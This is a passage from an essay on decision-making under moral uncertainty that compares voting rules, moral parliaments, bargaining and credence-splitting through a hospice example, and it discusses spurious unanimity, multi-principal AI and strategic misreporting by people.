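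The Borda count picks C, with 110 points against 100 for A and 90 for B. MacAskill and colleagues think this is clearly right, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and the last has the most credence. Voting theorists have also designed rules that pick the Condorcet winner if there is one and break the circle if there isn't. The Simpson–Kramer method, for example, picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. It also picks C, which loses its worst contest by 20 percentage points, while A and B each lose one by 40.

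### Why more credence can backfire

MacAskill and colleagues rely on a condition they call Updating Consistency to decide between the two kinds of rule. Suppose a theory and the agent's decision rule both rank X above Y. If she becomes more confident in that theory and reduces her other credences in proportion, the rule must not switch to ranking Y above X.

In one example, a commander is taking aid through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital as a distraction (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go moderately armed (C) or go heavily armed (D). She is torn between five moral views, and then hears arguments for the fifth.

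| Ranking | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5/16 | 5/20 |
| D, A, B, C | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| D, A, C, B | 3/16 | 3/20 |
| B, C, D, A | 4/16 | 4/20 |
| C, D, B, A | 1/16 | 5/20 |

Before the arguments, the Simpson–Kramer method picks D, because D's worst defeat, by 4/16, is smaller than any other option's. Afterwards, D loses to C by 8/20 and B's worst defeat is by only 2/20, so the method picks B, even though the view that gained credence ranks D above B. The Borda count instead switches from A to D, which that view ranks above A.

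If the rows were sixteen voters instead of sixteen shares of credence, the change would be like four more people voting, all of whom hold the last view. They would have got a result they preferred by staying at home. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that this sometimes happens under every rule that always picks a Condorcet winner when there is one. In an election, it is unfair to the people it harms and discourages them from voting. Neither objection applies to the commander, but it would be odd for her to do something worse by a theory's standards because she had found new evidence for that theory. Updating Consistency is therefore one of the few conditions with a good argument for it in both voting and moral uncertainty, though the two arguments are unrelated.

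Many scoring rules satisfy the condition. MacAskill and colleagues single out the Borda count by adding another condition, Cancellation, which requires all the options to tie if the agent's credence is evenly split over every pair of them. The Borda count is awkward for anybody who wants to hedge. If the hospice's views only rank the options, A gets 1.2 points, B gets 1 and C gets 0.8, so the director should choose A. B could never win, because it is second in both views and so always gets 1 point, while A gets 2*p* and C gets 2(1 − *p*). MacAskill and colleagues accept this as the equivalent of neutrality about risk. They would not use the Borda count at the hospice, though, because both views there supply scores.

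### Two slightly worse ways to convict

Tarsney made two objections in 2019 to using the Borda count for moral uncertainty. One is that it turns rankings into scores by treating every step down a ranking as equally large. Someone who believes that Kant's theory has no such distances between options cannot consistently use a rule that adds them.

The result also depends on how one divides up the options. Suppose Julia adds two slightly worse ways of convicting Smith to her list, such as reading the verdict in a mumble or after a pointless delay, and all three views rank both just below an ordinary conviction. A now gets 270 points and B gets 264, so she should convict him. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, makes the same complaint about the Borda count in group decisions. To avoid this, MacAskill and colleagues would divide A's size among its three versions.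 Tarsney doubts that any natural way of assigning sizes would keep the answer from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation.

Tarsney's alternative is the McKelvey uncovered set, which comes from voting theory. One option covers another if it beats that option head to head and does at least as well against every other option. The agent may choose any option that nothing covers. In Julia's case, the rule allows only the retrial, with or without the extra ways of convicting. It also mostly avoids the objection about new evidence. In the commander's case, it allows A, B and D before she hears the arguments and A, C and D afterwards, so C, the first choice of the view that gained credence, replaces B, its third choice.

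The uncovered set often gives little guidance. None of Jason's applicants covers another, so he may hire any of them, and his extra 10% of credence in the consequentialist view makes no difference. A committee could break such a tie with a vote or a lottery. Jason could also toss a coin, but he might reasonably expect his credences to favour one applicant. On balance, the uncovered set is safer if people can add extra options to the list, and the Borda count is better if the list is fixed and the agent needs a single answer.

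### Which of Arrow's conditions carry over

Arrow's theorem explains why every voting rule has some defect of this kind. Take at least three options and a finite number of voters, and suppose that a rule must turn every possible set of rankings into a complete collective ranking without circles. Arrow proved that it cannot also meet the following three conditions:

- **Pareto:** if everyone prefers X to Y, the collective ranking puts X above Y.
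- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the collective ranking of X and Y depends only on how each individual ranks X against Y.
- **Non-dictatorship:** there is no individual whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Majority voting fails because it can go round in a circle, as in Hiring Decision. The Borda count fails independence.

Arrow's theorem is less worrying for a single agent because dictatorship among theories harms nobody. My Favorite Theory makes the most likely theory a dictator, and the director's only objection is that the rule ignores relevant information. She also has less need for a rule that works for every possible set of rankings if Hurley was right that a moral value can rank given options in only one way.

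The case for the Pareto principle is stronger for moral theories than for people. If the director is certain that one of her two views is correct, and both rank X above Y, she is certain that X is better than Y. If her staff all agree, they may still all be mistaken, or may all prefer a rule that suits them but harms the patients. The usual argument for following them is that nobody entitled to a say objects, which is a weaker reason than certainty.

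Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if two people swap ballots, which expresses their equal standing. Most democratic rules satisfy it, though it is not one of Arrow's conditions. It makes no sense for theories, because the director should care a great deal whether the view with credence 0.6 or the one with 0.4 recommends A. A more suitable requirement is that the result should stay the same if she splits a theory into two identical copies and divides its credence between them. My Favorite Theory fails this requirement.

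Greaves and Cotton-Barratt warn that "independence" refers to two conditions. Arrow's version stops a rule from using information about how far apart two options are. This might be sensible if a group cannot compare its members' feelings, but a director who has comparable scores has no reason to ignore them. The other version, often called contraction consistency, says that if an agent would choose X from a list, she should still choose X after other options are removed. Everyone has reason to want this because it keeps their choices consistent, and groups also have reason to want it because it protects them against rigged agendas.

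Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the point with Abdullah, who awards a grant and is torn between two forms of utilitarianism.

| Application | Counting all animals | Counting only humans |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah has credence 0.5 in each view and rescales their scores to have equal variance. Without the rat experiment, eradicating the disease wins. With it, the first view's scores spread out so much that rescaling nearly erases that view's differences between the other three applications, and the cash transfers win narrowly. Adding an application that Abdullah would never fund therefore changes which one he funds. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest leaving out of the rescaling any option that another option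 beats on one view without being worse on any other, which would exclude the rat experiment.

Individual rights do not carry over at all. In 1970 Sen described a prude and a libertine with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. Suppose each has the right to decide whether he reads the book or nobody does. Respecting these rights means ranking nobody reading it above the prude reading it, and the libertine reading it above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the libertine reading it, so under the Pareto principle that outcome must rank higher, and each of the three outcomes ends up below another. Sen proved that no rule can always avoid such cycles while respecting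 both the Pareto principle and even a minimal private sphere for two people.

Each member of staff is entitled to decide some personal matters without interference from the others. Even if the staff adopt A by a large majority, a nurse may claim the right to let a colleague break the news, and averaging everybody's scores would not protect her. A moral theory has no personal matters to decide, so view 1 has no such claim against view 2. If patients have a right to know their prognosis, that right is part of view 1's assessment of the options, and the director's credence in view 1 already takes it into account.

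### Delegates inside one head

An agent could model her decision on a parliament rather than on a voting rule alone. Nick Bostrom suggested this in 2006, and Newberry and Ord have developed the idea. The agent imagines that each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote, believing that a lottery will pick the winner and that each option's chance equals its share of the votes. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

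The hospice director would have sixty delegates for view 1 and forty for view 2. If the delegates fail to agree, they expect a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C, which is worth 6 points on view 1 and 4 on view 2. B is worth 8 and 7, so they should all vote for it. This result doesn't depend on comparing points across views, so it would be the same if view 2's scores were 0, 70 and 100.

The rules differ further in Newberry and Ord's own example. Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that vertebrates' welfare matters too, 10% that all animals' welfare does, and 20% that eating pork is forbidden. My Favorite Theory recommends the pork pie. My Favorite Option recommends linguine with clams, which is permissible on two views with a combined credence of 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on lentil curry, which few delegates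 would rank first but none strongly opposes.

The model doesn't do everything its proponents want. Under their preferred voting method, the delegates would reject the poor compromise that scored 4 on both views, as the average does. With fifty delegates on each side, that method's lottery is worth 5 to each side, so neither would trade it for the compromise.

A parliament that considers one decision at a time can also make cyclical choices, or a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory. Newberry and Ord acknowledge that deciding everything at once would solve both problems, but that no one could do it. They add that specifying the ideal parliament may be as hard as working out how to govern a country.

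The false lottery works only with imaginary voters. It gives the majority a reason to make concessions without any risk that a fringe option will win. Real staff would soon notice that the lottery never takes place, and the trustees would have lied to them. A real lottery would be honest and would give the forty some chance of getting their way, which Newberry and Ord count among the attractions of this kind of voting. But within one agent, a permanent majority oppresses nobody, so the model has to be judged by the choices it recommends.

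### A bargain that never quite ignores anyone

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt drop the voting and keep the negotiation. They use a version of the Nash bargaining solution, which economists use to predict or recommend agreements between people. For two views with scores *u*₁ and *u*₂, the agent maximizes

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)ᵖ × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)¹⁻ᵖ,

where *p* is her credence in view 1, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what each view gets if the talks fail. She may also choose lotteries between options.

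If failure means the worst score on each view, which is 0, B scores 8⁰·⁶ × 7⁰·⁴, or about 7.6, while A and C both score 0. No lottery does better, so the director should choose B. The result becomes stranger as her confidence in view 1 grows. At a credence of 0.9, she should give A and B equal chances. At 0.99, she should still give B a one-in-twenty chance, although choosing by the average would mean choosing A outright. This is because an option that scores 0 on view 2 makes the whole product 0 as long as she has any credence in that view.

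This makes sense among people because the forty can walk out, so the sixty have to offer them something to reach an agreement. The director is weighing theories, which can't leave an agreement, so she would be running a small risk of doing what she is nearly sure is second best without benefiting anyone.

Bargaining also depends on how the agent groups her decisions. Under bargaining, Jenny should toss a coin if she is deciding only whether to kill one person or let two die. But suppose she is also deciding whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to preventing human extinction. The donation matters far more than the killing on her utilitarian theory, and far less on her common-sense theory. If she treats the two issues as one decision, she follows each theory on the issue that matters more under it, so she lets the two die and donates to preventing extinction. This is a sensible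 trade, but she has to know which decisions belong together, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any grouping short of a whole life is arbitrary. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness on a fixed scale gives the same answers however she groups separate issues. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leaned towards that approach in their 2019 draft, but in the version published in 2024 they call it an open question whether it is better than bargaining.

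### Splitting the money

Many people would rather divide money between causes than choose one. Lloyd imagines a banker who plans to give away most of her earnings. She has credence 0.6 in a theory that favours global health charities and 0.4 in one that favours helping future generations. Lloyd thinks she should divide her donations 60/40. Like Kaczmarek and colleagues, he treats each theory as if it owned a share of her money and could trade it. When a choice can't be divided, he instead treats each theory as if it owned a share of the chances in a lottery, which it could also trade.

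Maximizing expected choiceworthiness supports such a split only by coincidence. Lloyd supposes, for illustration, that on either theory a dollar to the cause that theory favours does five times as much good as a dollar to the other. A dollar for health is then worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, and a dollar for future people is worth 2.6. These values are the same for every dollar, so she should give everything to health. Dividing the money 60/40 lowers the average value per dollar to 3.08.

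If sixty of a hundred donors hold one opinion and forty hold the other, a sixty-forty split of the money needs no special theory, because each donor owns a hundredth of it and spends that share as they think best. Lloyd's model applies the same split to one person's moral uncertainty, where there is no separate ownership to justify it. The banker owns all the money, and each theory is about what she should do with all of it.

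She might also have reason to split if the first million does more good than the second, or if she is averse to moral risk. The right division would then depend on how fast the benefits decline or how averse she is, and it need not be 60/40. It would be exactly 60/40 if, for example, she valued each cause's share by its logarithm, but it is hard to see why everybody should. A stronger reason to split is that it limits fanaticism, since a theory with credence 0.001 controls only a thousandth of the budget. But splitting also limits such a theory when it is right about enormous stakes.

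Lloyd considers whether the wish to split is just a bias. Investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings in bonds, while those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths in stocks. Lloyd answers that his intuition about moral cases survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about investments. This is some evidence against the bias explanation, but the model still lacks an explanation of why credence should work like ownership.

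Kaczmarek and colleagues show why trade is essential to this approach. In one of their cases, Jane is equally torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and a view on which creating anyone is bad. If she splits her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the two programmes cancel out. On both views malaria nets are better than nothing, so the imaginary owners should agree to buy nets. Two real donors with these views would need a contract and might not trust each other to keep it, whereas Jane only needs to notice that the programmes cancel out. She would also choose the nets if she took an ordinary average of the two views, as long as she treated their stakes as equal.

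### The view that none of these rules is needed

All these rules assume that the director's moral credences affect what she ought to do. Weatherson, Harman and Hedden deny this. They think she ought to choose A if view 1 is true and C if view 2 is true, however confident she is in either. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill says that many or even most philosophers take this position, and calls it silly.

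Kaczmarek and colleagues distinguish three senses of "should". What a person objectively should do depends on all the facts. What she subjectively should do depends on her beliefs about ordinary facts, and what she "super-subjectively" should do depends on her moral beliefs as well. A sceptic can reasonably accept the first two senses and reject only the third. On this view, the doctor with three skin drugs should choose the safe one because she doesn't know which drug is lethal, but the director's moral doubts give her no similar reason to prefer B.

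The sceptics have to explain why the two cases differ. Weatherson argues that the doctor cares about her patient, whereas the director would be caring about rightness as such. But when the director worries that A might be cruel, she is worrying about a family rather than her moral record. She can care about patients and their families directly and still not know what that care requires of her.

Harman's worry about excuses is a good reason not to treat sincere doubt as a defence for everything, but it doesn't follow that doubt should have no effect on a decision. A director may be to blame for credences that come from a grudge against interfering relatives, but some choices can still be better than others given those credences.

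My Favorite Theory, the Borda count, parliaments and bargaining all work without comparisons between theories, so Hedden's objection that any rule would need such impossible comparisons is too broad. But My Favorite Theory ignores how much is at stake, the Borda count depends on the list of options, and parliaments and bargaining depend on how the agent groups her decisions. Hedden could fairly say that no rule is satisfactory for theories that share no scale. That would leave the director without a complete rule, but she could still rule out any option that is worse than another on at least one view and better on none, which requires no comparison between theories.

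Sceptics can also point to a regress. If the director is unsure whether to follow her favourite theory or the average, she seems to need another rule to settle that doubt, and then perhaps another. They can argue that if she has to stop somewhere, she might as well do whatever the true moral theory requires. But people can be just as unsure how to handle risks about ordinary facts, and nobody concludes from this that a doctor should ignore the chance that a drug is lethal.

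This scepticism has no direct counterpart for groups. A philosopher who takes the first-order moral approach can tell a legislature to pass whatever law is right, but the legislators still need a way to decide which law that is. All hundred staff could agree that the hospice ought to do what is truly right and that their credences are irrelevant. Sixty would still say that it ought to adopt A and forty that it ought to adopt C, so they would have to vote.

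## When people disagree about the facts or misreport their views

So far, everyone at the hospice has agreed about how patients and families will react to each rule and has given honest scores. In real groups, people often disagree about the facts and misreport their views. A single director may be unsure about the facts as well as ethics, but she has only one set of factual beliefs and gains nothing by giving herself false scores.

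### Ann and Bob

Suppose the hospice is considering a form on which new patients name the people who should hear their prognosis. The form will have one of two results. Under X, most patients name themselves and learn more than they do now. Under Y, relatives fill in most of the forms and gain more control than they have now. Ann, a nurse who holds view 1, values X at 9 and Y at −11, compared with 0 for having no form. Bob, who holds view 2, values X at −11 and Y at 9. Ann thinks X is 90% likely, and Bob thinks Y is 90% likely.

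Ann expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−11) = 7. Bob also expects 7, so they both want the form. But the trustees might average the two nurses' beliefs, which makes X and Y equally likely, and add the nurses' values. X is worth 9 − 11 = −2 in total, and so is Y. The trustees would therefore expect −2 and reject a form that both nurses want. Research into how patients would use the form wouldn't change this, because the total is −2 whichever result occurs.

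Now suppose the director is torn between Ann's values and Bob's. She may have no idea how patients will use the form, but she has one probability, *q*, that it will lead to X. The form's expected value is 20*q* − 11 on Ann's values and 9 − 20*q* on Bob's. The first is positive only if *q* is above 0.55, and the second only if *q* is below 0.45, so the form is never worth adopting on both sets of values. If *q* is between 0.45 and 0.55, it is worth rejecting on both.

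### Spurious unanimity

Choosing a formula more carefully would not solve the trustees' problem. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered groups that combine their members' beliefs and values separately, then maximize expected utility. They required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share and never to choose an option when everyone would prefer another. They proved that only a dictatorial way of combining beliefs, which takes the group's beliefs from one member, meets these conditions.

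A group that adopts one person's beliefs can still reject a policy everyone wants if it also counts other people's values. Suppose the trustees adopt Ann's beliefs and give her values a weight of 0.7 and Bob's 0.3. They now approve the form, with an expected value of 2.2. But suppose another policy is worth 1 to Ann whatever happens and still worth −11 to Bob under X and 9 under Y. Ann and Bob both want it, since she expects 1 and he expects 7. By Ann's beliefs, however, Bob's expected value is −9, so the trustees calculate 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−9) = −2 and reject it. Somebody could design a policy that causes this problem as long as Bob's values have any weight.

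Allowing people to be vague about probabilities doesn't help much. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) studies people who regard some probabilities as more plausible than others instead of settling on one. A planner who respects every unanimous preference must still ignore somebody, unless there is a set of probabilities that everyone considers most plausible. Even a slight difference between people's best guesses is enough to cause the conflict.

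The usual response is to give up the Pareto principle in such cases. The economist Philippe Mongin gave the best-known argument for doing so in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), which he wrote in 1997. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some want it because they think it will bring in so many goods and people that the old way of life, which they dislike, will disappear. The rest love the old way of life and think the bridge will only make it a little more convenient. An international organization has offered to pay, so cost is not an issue. Mongin claims that the organization should give no weight to this agreement, which he calls spurious unanimity because people agree about what to do while their reasons conflict.

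Mongin argues that a preference alone gives an impartial observer no reason to act. The observer has to look at people's reasons for their preferences, and here those reasons conflict. This leaves open whether the observer should support or oppose the bridge. Such cases are not rare. Mongin shows that in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, two people who assign different probabilities to events and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways will spuriously agree about infinitely many choices.

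Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give another example, in which two gentlemen agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Both think so, and at least one of them is badly wrong. Gilboa and his co-authors propose that society should have to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum of utilities then still works, and society's probabilities must also be a weighted sum of individual ones. This is close to what the trustees did with Ann and Bob, so on this approach they were entitled to reject the form.

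Averaging probabilities has its own flaw, which is that the result can depend on whether people average before or after they take new evidence into account. Suppose a trial at another hospice produces a result that Ann and Bob agree is nine times as likely if X is coming than if Y is. Ann's probability for X rises from 90% to about 99%, and Bob's rises from 10% to 50%, so their new average is about 74%. If the trustees had averaged first, their probability would have risen from 50% to 90%. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group can avoid such inconsistencies by combining values linearly but beliefs geometrically, which means multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. In this case, the geometric method gives 90% in either order. It would not fix the problem with the form, though, because no probability makes the total better than −2.

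Before using any formula, the trustees should get Ann and Bob to talk to each other. If each thinks the other is an equally good judge of how patients behave, both should move towards 50%. At 50%, each expects −1 from the form, so neither wants it any more.

Talking can also reveal things that averaging people's probabilities would miss. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and then put it back. Each sees only their own ball. An observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even, and both say odd. Someone would say this only after drawing a white ball, since the other person's ball is probably black. So both must have drawn white, and the number is two, which is even. Both answers were reasonable but wrong, and an observer who averaged their probabilities would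 also be wrong.

A group can even reach a spurious agreement through indecision. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) gives the example of two politicians considering a reform that would give one of them 30 and the other −70, with events determining who gains. They agree that the first politician's probability of gaining is between 20% and 80%. Each can point to a probability in that range at which the reform is worth 10 to them, so neither will say that the status quo is at least as good. A society that stays silent whenever all its members do can't say so either, although the reform leaves the two politicians 40 worse off in total whatever happens.

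This version of the problem can arise in one mind. Suppose the director is sure only that *q* lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The form is worth 5 on Ann's values if *q* is 0.8, and 5 on Bob's if *q* is 0.2, so she might conclude that neither view rules it out. She can avoid this mistake by comparing the two views at the same probability. Ann and Bob cannot do the same, because they actually believe different things about *q*.

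### Settling bets

Mongin's observer is impartial and has no stake in the outcome, but people deciding whether to share control of something may care much less about whether their agreement is spurious. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) ask what a machine should do if it acts for several owners, whom they call principals, with different values and beliefs. They want shared machines to be attractive enough that countries, for example, will build a powerful AI system together instead of racing to build rival ones. They therefore look for efficient policies, meaning ones where no alternative would make one owner better off without making another worse off, with each owner judging by their own values and beliefs.

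In their example, two people own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but one is 90% sure that it will be red and the other is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever guessed the colour correctly, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both owners prefer the second policy, which is a bet on the cake's colour.

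A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this policy. If it gives the owners roughly equal weight, it always cuts the cake in half, and if it strongly favours one of them, that person always gets the whole cake. Critch and Russell prove that an efficient policy has to let the weights move. At each step, the robot chooses the action that maximizes

*w*₁ × *P*₁ × *E*₁ + *w*₂ × *P*₂ × *E*₂,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the owners' starting weights, *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities they gave in advance to what the robot has since observed, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the utilities they expect from the action, each by their own beliefs. Suppose the starting weights are equal and the cake is red. The owner who expected red now has a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the other has 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving the whole cake to the owner with the greater weight scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while cutting it in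 half scores only 10. If the same owner is right again by the same margin, their priority rises from nine times the other's to eighty-one times. If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never move, and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

With this formula, the machine adopts the form, because Ann's expected value based on her beliefs and Bob's based on his are both 7. It therefore acts on the kind of agreement that Mongin would ignore. The two positions are compatible if they apply to different questions. The owners of a cake may gamble with it, since nobody else loses anything. The hospice form mostly affects patients and relatives, who have not agreed to any bet, so the trustees have good reason to ask whether the form will do any good instead of counting the nurses who want it.

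Even for the owners, the result depends on strong assumptions. They must know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they must stick to the deal after one of them has lost. Efficiency also doesn't determine what the starting weights should be. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, that a policy serving only one owner is efficient too.

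### Why a moral theory cannot win a bet

The weights shift by the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Critch and Russell prove their theorem by imagining a single agent that is unsure which owner is right. This agent assumes that one of the two owners is right about both the world and what to value, so it treats a red cake as evidence about whose values are correct.

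The hospice director should not reason like this. If most patients name themselves on the form, Ann's prediction was better than Bob's, and the director should trust Ann more the next time they disagree about patients. But the director has learned nothing about whether truthfulness matters more than family care. Critch calls the link between the two questions a fiction and notes that mixing "is" and "ought" is often considered a type error, a programmer's term for treating one kind of thing as another. He speculates that if a person's mind works like a compromise between several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, a shift towards the outlook that predicts best might feel to them like discovering the answer to a moral question.

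The robot's owner who wins the bet gains priority because the other owner accepted it, and the winner would have a complaint if the robot refused to pay out. A moral theory cannot accept a bet, and most theories make no predictions about patients that could prove right or wrong.

### When factual beliefs depend on moral ones

Podgorski illustrates an exception in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem* with a story about an angel. Heloise has credence 0.5 in each of two moral theories. An angel, who she knows is honest and understands perfectly what is good, brings her a box and tells her that something very good will happen if she opens it. She can tell from the squeal inside that it contains one of two rare creatures, an azzip or a buzzip. On theory A, releasing an azzip has a value of 1 and releasing a buzzip has a value of −2. On theory B, the values are swapped.

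Heloise thinks each creature is equally likely, but she knows that opening the box would be good. If theory A is true, the angel must have brought an azzip, and if theory B is true, a buzzip. The usual method uses the equal probabilities for both theories, so opening the box has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 on each. This implies that she should leave it shut, which is clearly wrong. Podgorski's solution is to evaluate each theory using the factual beliefs she would have if that theory were true. Opening the box then has a value of 1 on both theories.

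The hospice director could be in a similar position. Suppose a former director, whose moral judgement she trusts more than her own, designed the form to do as much good as possible but never explained what it was for. Her predecessor probably knew which view is correct, so the form probably leads to X if view 1 is correct and to Y if view 2 is. She might then put the chance of X at 90% if view 1 (Ann's values) is correct and 10% if view 2 (Bob's) is. The form is now worth 7 on both sets of values, just as it was for the two nurses, and she should adopt it. The agreement between her two views is genuine here, because whichever is correct, the form will probably do good by that view's standards. The outcome would also be evidence about ethics, so the link that Critch calls a fiction would be real for her. If she began with a credence of 0.5 in each view and the form led to X, her credence in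 view 1 should rise to 0.9.

Learning which moral theory is true would rarely change someone's empirical predictions. As Podgorski says, discovering that utilitarianism is true would not change anyone's mind about whether a policy will raise GDP. Such a discovery would matter mainly for predictions about someone who responds to moral reasons, such as a god or a wise friend.

Podgorski also uses the story against Weatherson and others who deny that moral doubts affect what a person ought to do. Suppose a devil brings an identical box and promises that something very bad will happen if Heloise opens it. Her beliefs about which creature is inside are the same as before, so a rule based only on her factual beliefs and the true moral theory must have the same result for both boxes, and it will be wrong about one of them. These philosophers could respond with Weatherson's objection to caring about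 rightness as such. Podgorski replies that the story works just as well if the angel promises something fair or kind, and nobody thinks it odd to care about fairness or kindness.

### A nurse who exaggerates

Ann and Bob gave honest answers, but Critch warns that people negotiating over a shared machine may misreport their beliefs or pretend they would do well without a deal. The problem is much older than AI and affects even a simple average.

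With the hospice's three original options, the hundred staff's honest scores total 600 for A, 760 for B and 400 for C, so B wins. Suppose one nurse who holds view 1 scores option A, telling patients everything, at 200 when her honest score is 10. A's total rises to 790 and A wins. By their honest scores, she gains 2 points by lying, and each of her forty colleagues who hold view 2 loses 7. One of those colleagues could respond next time by scoring C at 1,000.

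The trustees could limit scores to between 0 and 10. No nurse could then change the result alone, but twenty-one of the sixty could by scoring B at 0 instead of 8, which would cut its total to 592. If everyone on both sides exaggerates as far as the limits allow, A gets 600 points and B gets at most 400. The result then depends only on how many people prefer each option, and the trustees lose the information about strength of opinion that they wanted from the scores.

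Asking only for rankings doesn't solve the problem. Under the Borda count, honest staff give A 120 points, B 100 and C 80. The forty can do better by pretending B is their favourite. B then wins with 140 points, and the hospice gets a compromise they much prefer to A. The result of this lie is fairly good, but if the sixty expect it, they may rank B last to stop it. If the forty then vote honestly after all, C wins by 140 points to 120, and the majority gets the option it likes least.

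Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that nearly every voting rule has this weakness. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that always pick a single winner without using chance, allow at least three options to win, and let people rank the options in any order. Under every such rule except a dictatorship, someone can gain in some situations by misreporting their ranking. The theorem does not establish that people will often lie, or that they will know enough about each other's votes to do it successfully.

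Researchers have begun to apply the theorem to preference learning, in which developers train an AI system on people's choices between pairs of outputs. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that in the worst case one dishonest person can ruin the result almost completely. In the paper's example, that person pretends to care intensely about a feature of the outputs that matters to nobody, which moves the system away from what everyone else wants. But with *k* people, any method that gives them no reason to lie can do *k* times worse than the best policy in some cases.

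Each way around the theorem has a drawback. The trustees could draw one member of staff at random and adopt that person's favourite option. Nobody would have a reason to lie, since their answer would matter only if they were drawn. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a similar lottery works for AI systems under certain assumptions about people's values. They also show that a system can remove any gain from exaggerating by settling each question separately and counting only which way each person would decide it. At the hospice, however, all hundred staff would prefer B to the lottery. Counting only the direction of preferences would favour A over B by sixty to forty, however much the forty disliked A.

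Using the median helps when the choice is a single number. Suppose five nurses are deciding how many days after admission to discuss the prognosis, and they prefer 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 days. Both the average and the median are 4. If the nurse who wants 7 says 22, the average rises to the 7 she wants, but the median stays at 4. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a version of this for preference learning that makes honesty nearly optimal, though only under restrictive assumptions about which policies are available.

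### Can anything inside one mind misreport?

A moral theory's scores for how much is at stake are part of what the theory claims, so they cannot misrepresent it. The director also has no motive to enter false scores, because she is doing the calculation to find out what she should do.

Strategic behavior could return if she imagines a moral parliament, whose delegates might exaggerate as real politicians do. Newberry and Ord mention the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in a footnote and suggest stipulating that delegates don't vote strategically. They can do this, just as they can use a false lottery, because the delegates are imaginary. They similarly describe maximizing expected choiceworthiness as a parliament in which delegates score every option and may not vote strategically. The hospice's trustees can't make their staff honest by stipulation. A rule that is hopeless for a committee because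 it rewards lying may therefore work well for one person.

Motivated reasoning is harder to dismiss. Suppose the director dreads telling patients that they are dying. She may find the arguments for view 2 more convincing than they are, or overestimate how much patients suffer when they hear bad news. Her credence in view 2 might rise to 0.8 without any new evidence, and she would then choose C. This resembles the nurse's exaggeration, since a wish for a certain outcome has distorted the inputs. But the director's distortion comes from her wish to avoid a painful conversation, which isn't one of the moral views she is weighing, and view 2 is not an agent that can promote itself or benefit from her choice. She also deceives herself, whereas the nurse knows her real scores.

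The remedies differ too. The trustees can discourage exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people say they feel. If the director ignored the stakes in the same way, she would discard information she needs, when she might be able to correct her bias directly. She could write down her credences before working out which option they favour, or ask whether she would find the same argument convincing if it favoured having the conversation. Someone who knows she always talks herself into the comfortable option might still do well to commit to a cruder rule, much as a group does.

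If the mind is made up of parts that compete for control, something closer to strategic misreporting might happen inside it. For example, a person's loyalty to a friend could make every harm to strangers look small. But it is doubtful that such a part has its own beliefs or can anticipate how the rest of the mind will respond. Without these abilities, it could hardly plan to distort a decision, even if it does distort it.

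The director is much more vulnerable to strategic misreporting when she relies on other people. If she treats her staff's opinions as evidence about which view is correct, a nurse who is 60% sure of view 1 has a reason to claim to be certain of it.

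## Collecting judgements from people who are themselves uncertain

Honest people can also mislead the director if nobody asks how sure they are. Until now, the hundred staff have been certain of their views and only the director has been in doubt. In most real groups, people disagree and many are also unsure, so anyone who collects their opinions is measuring disagreement and uncertainty together.

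### Averaging credences or counting votes

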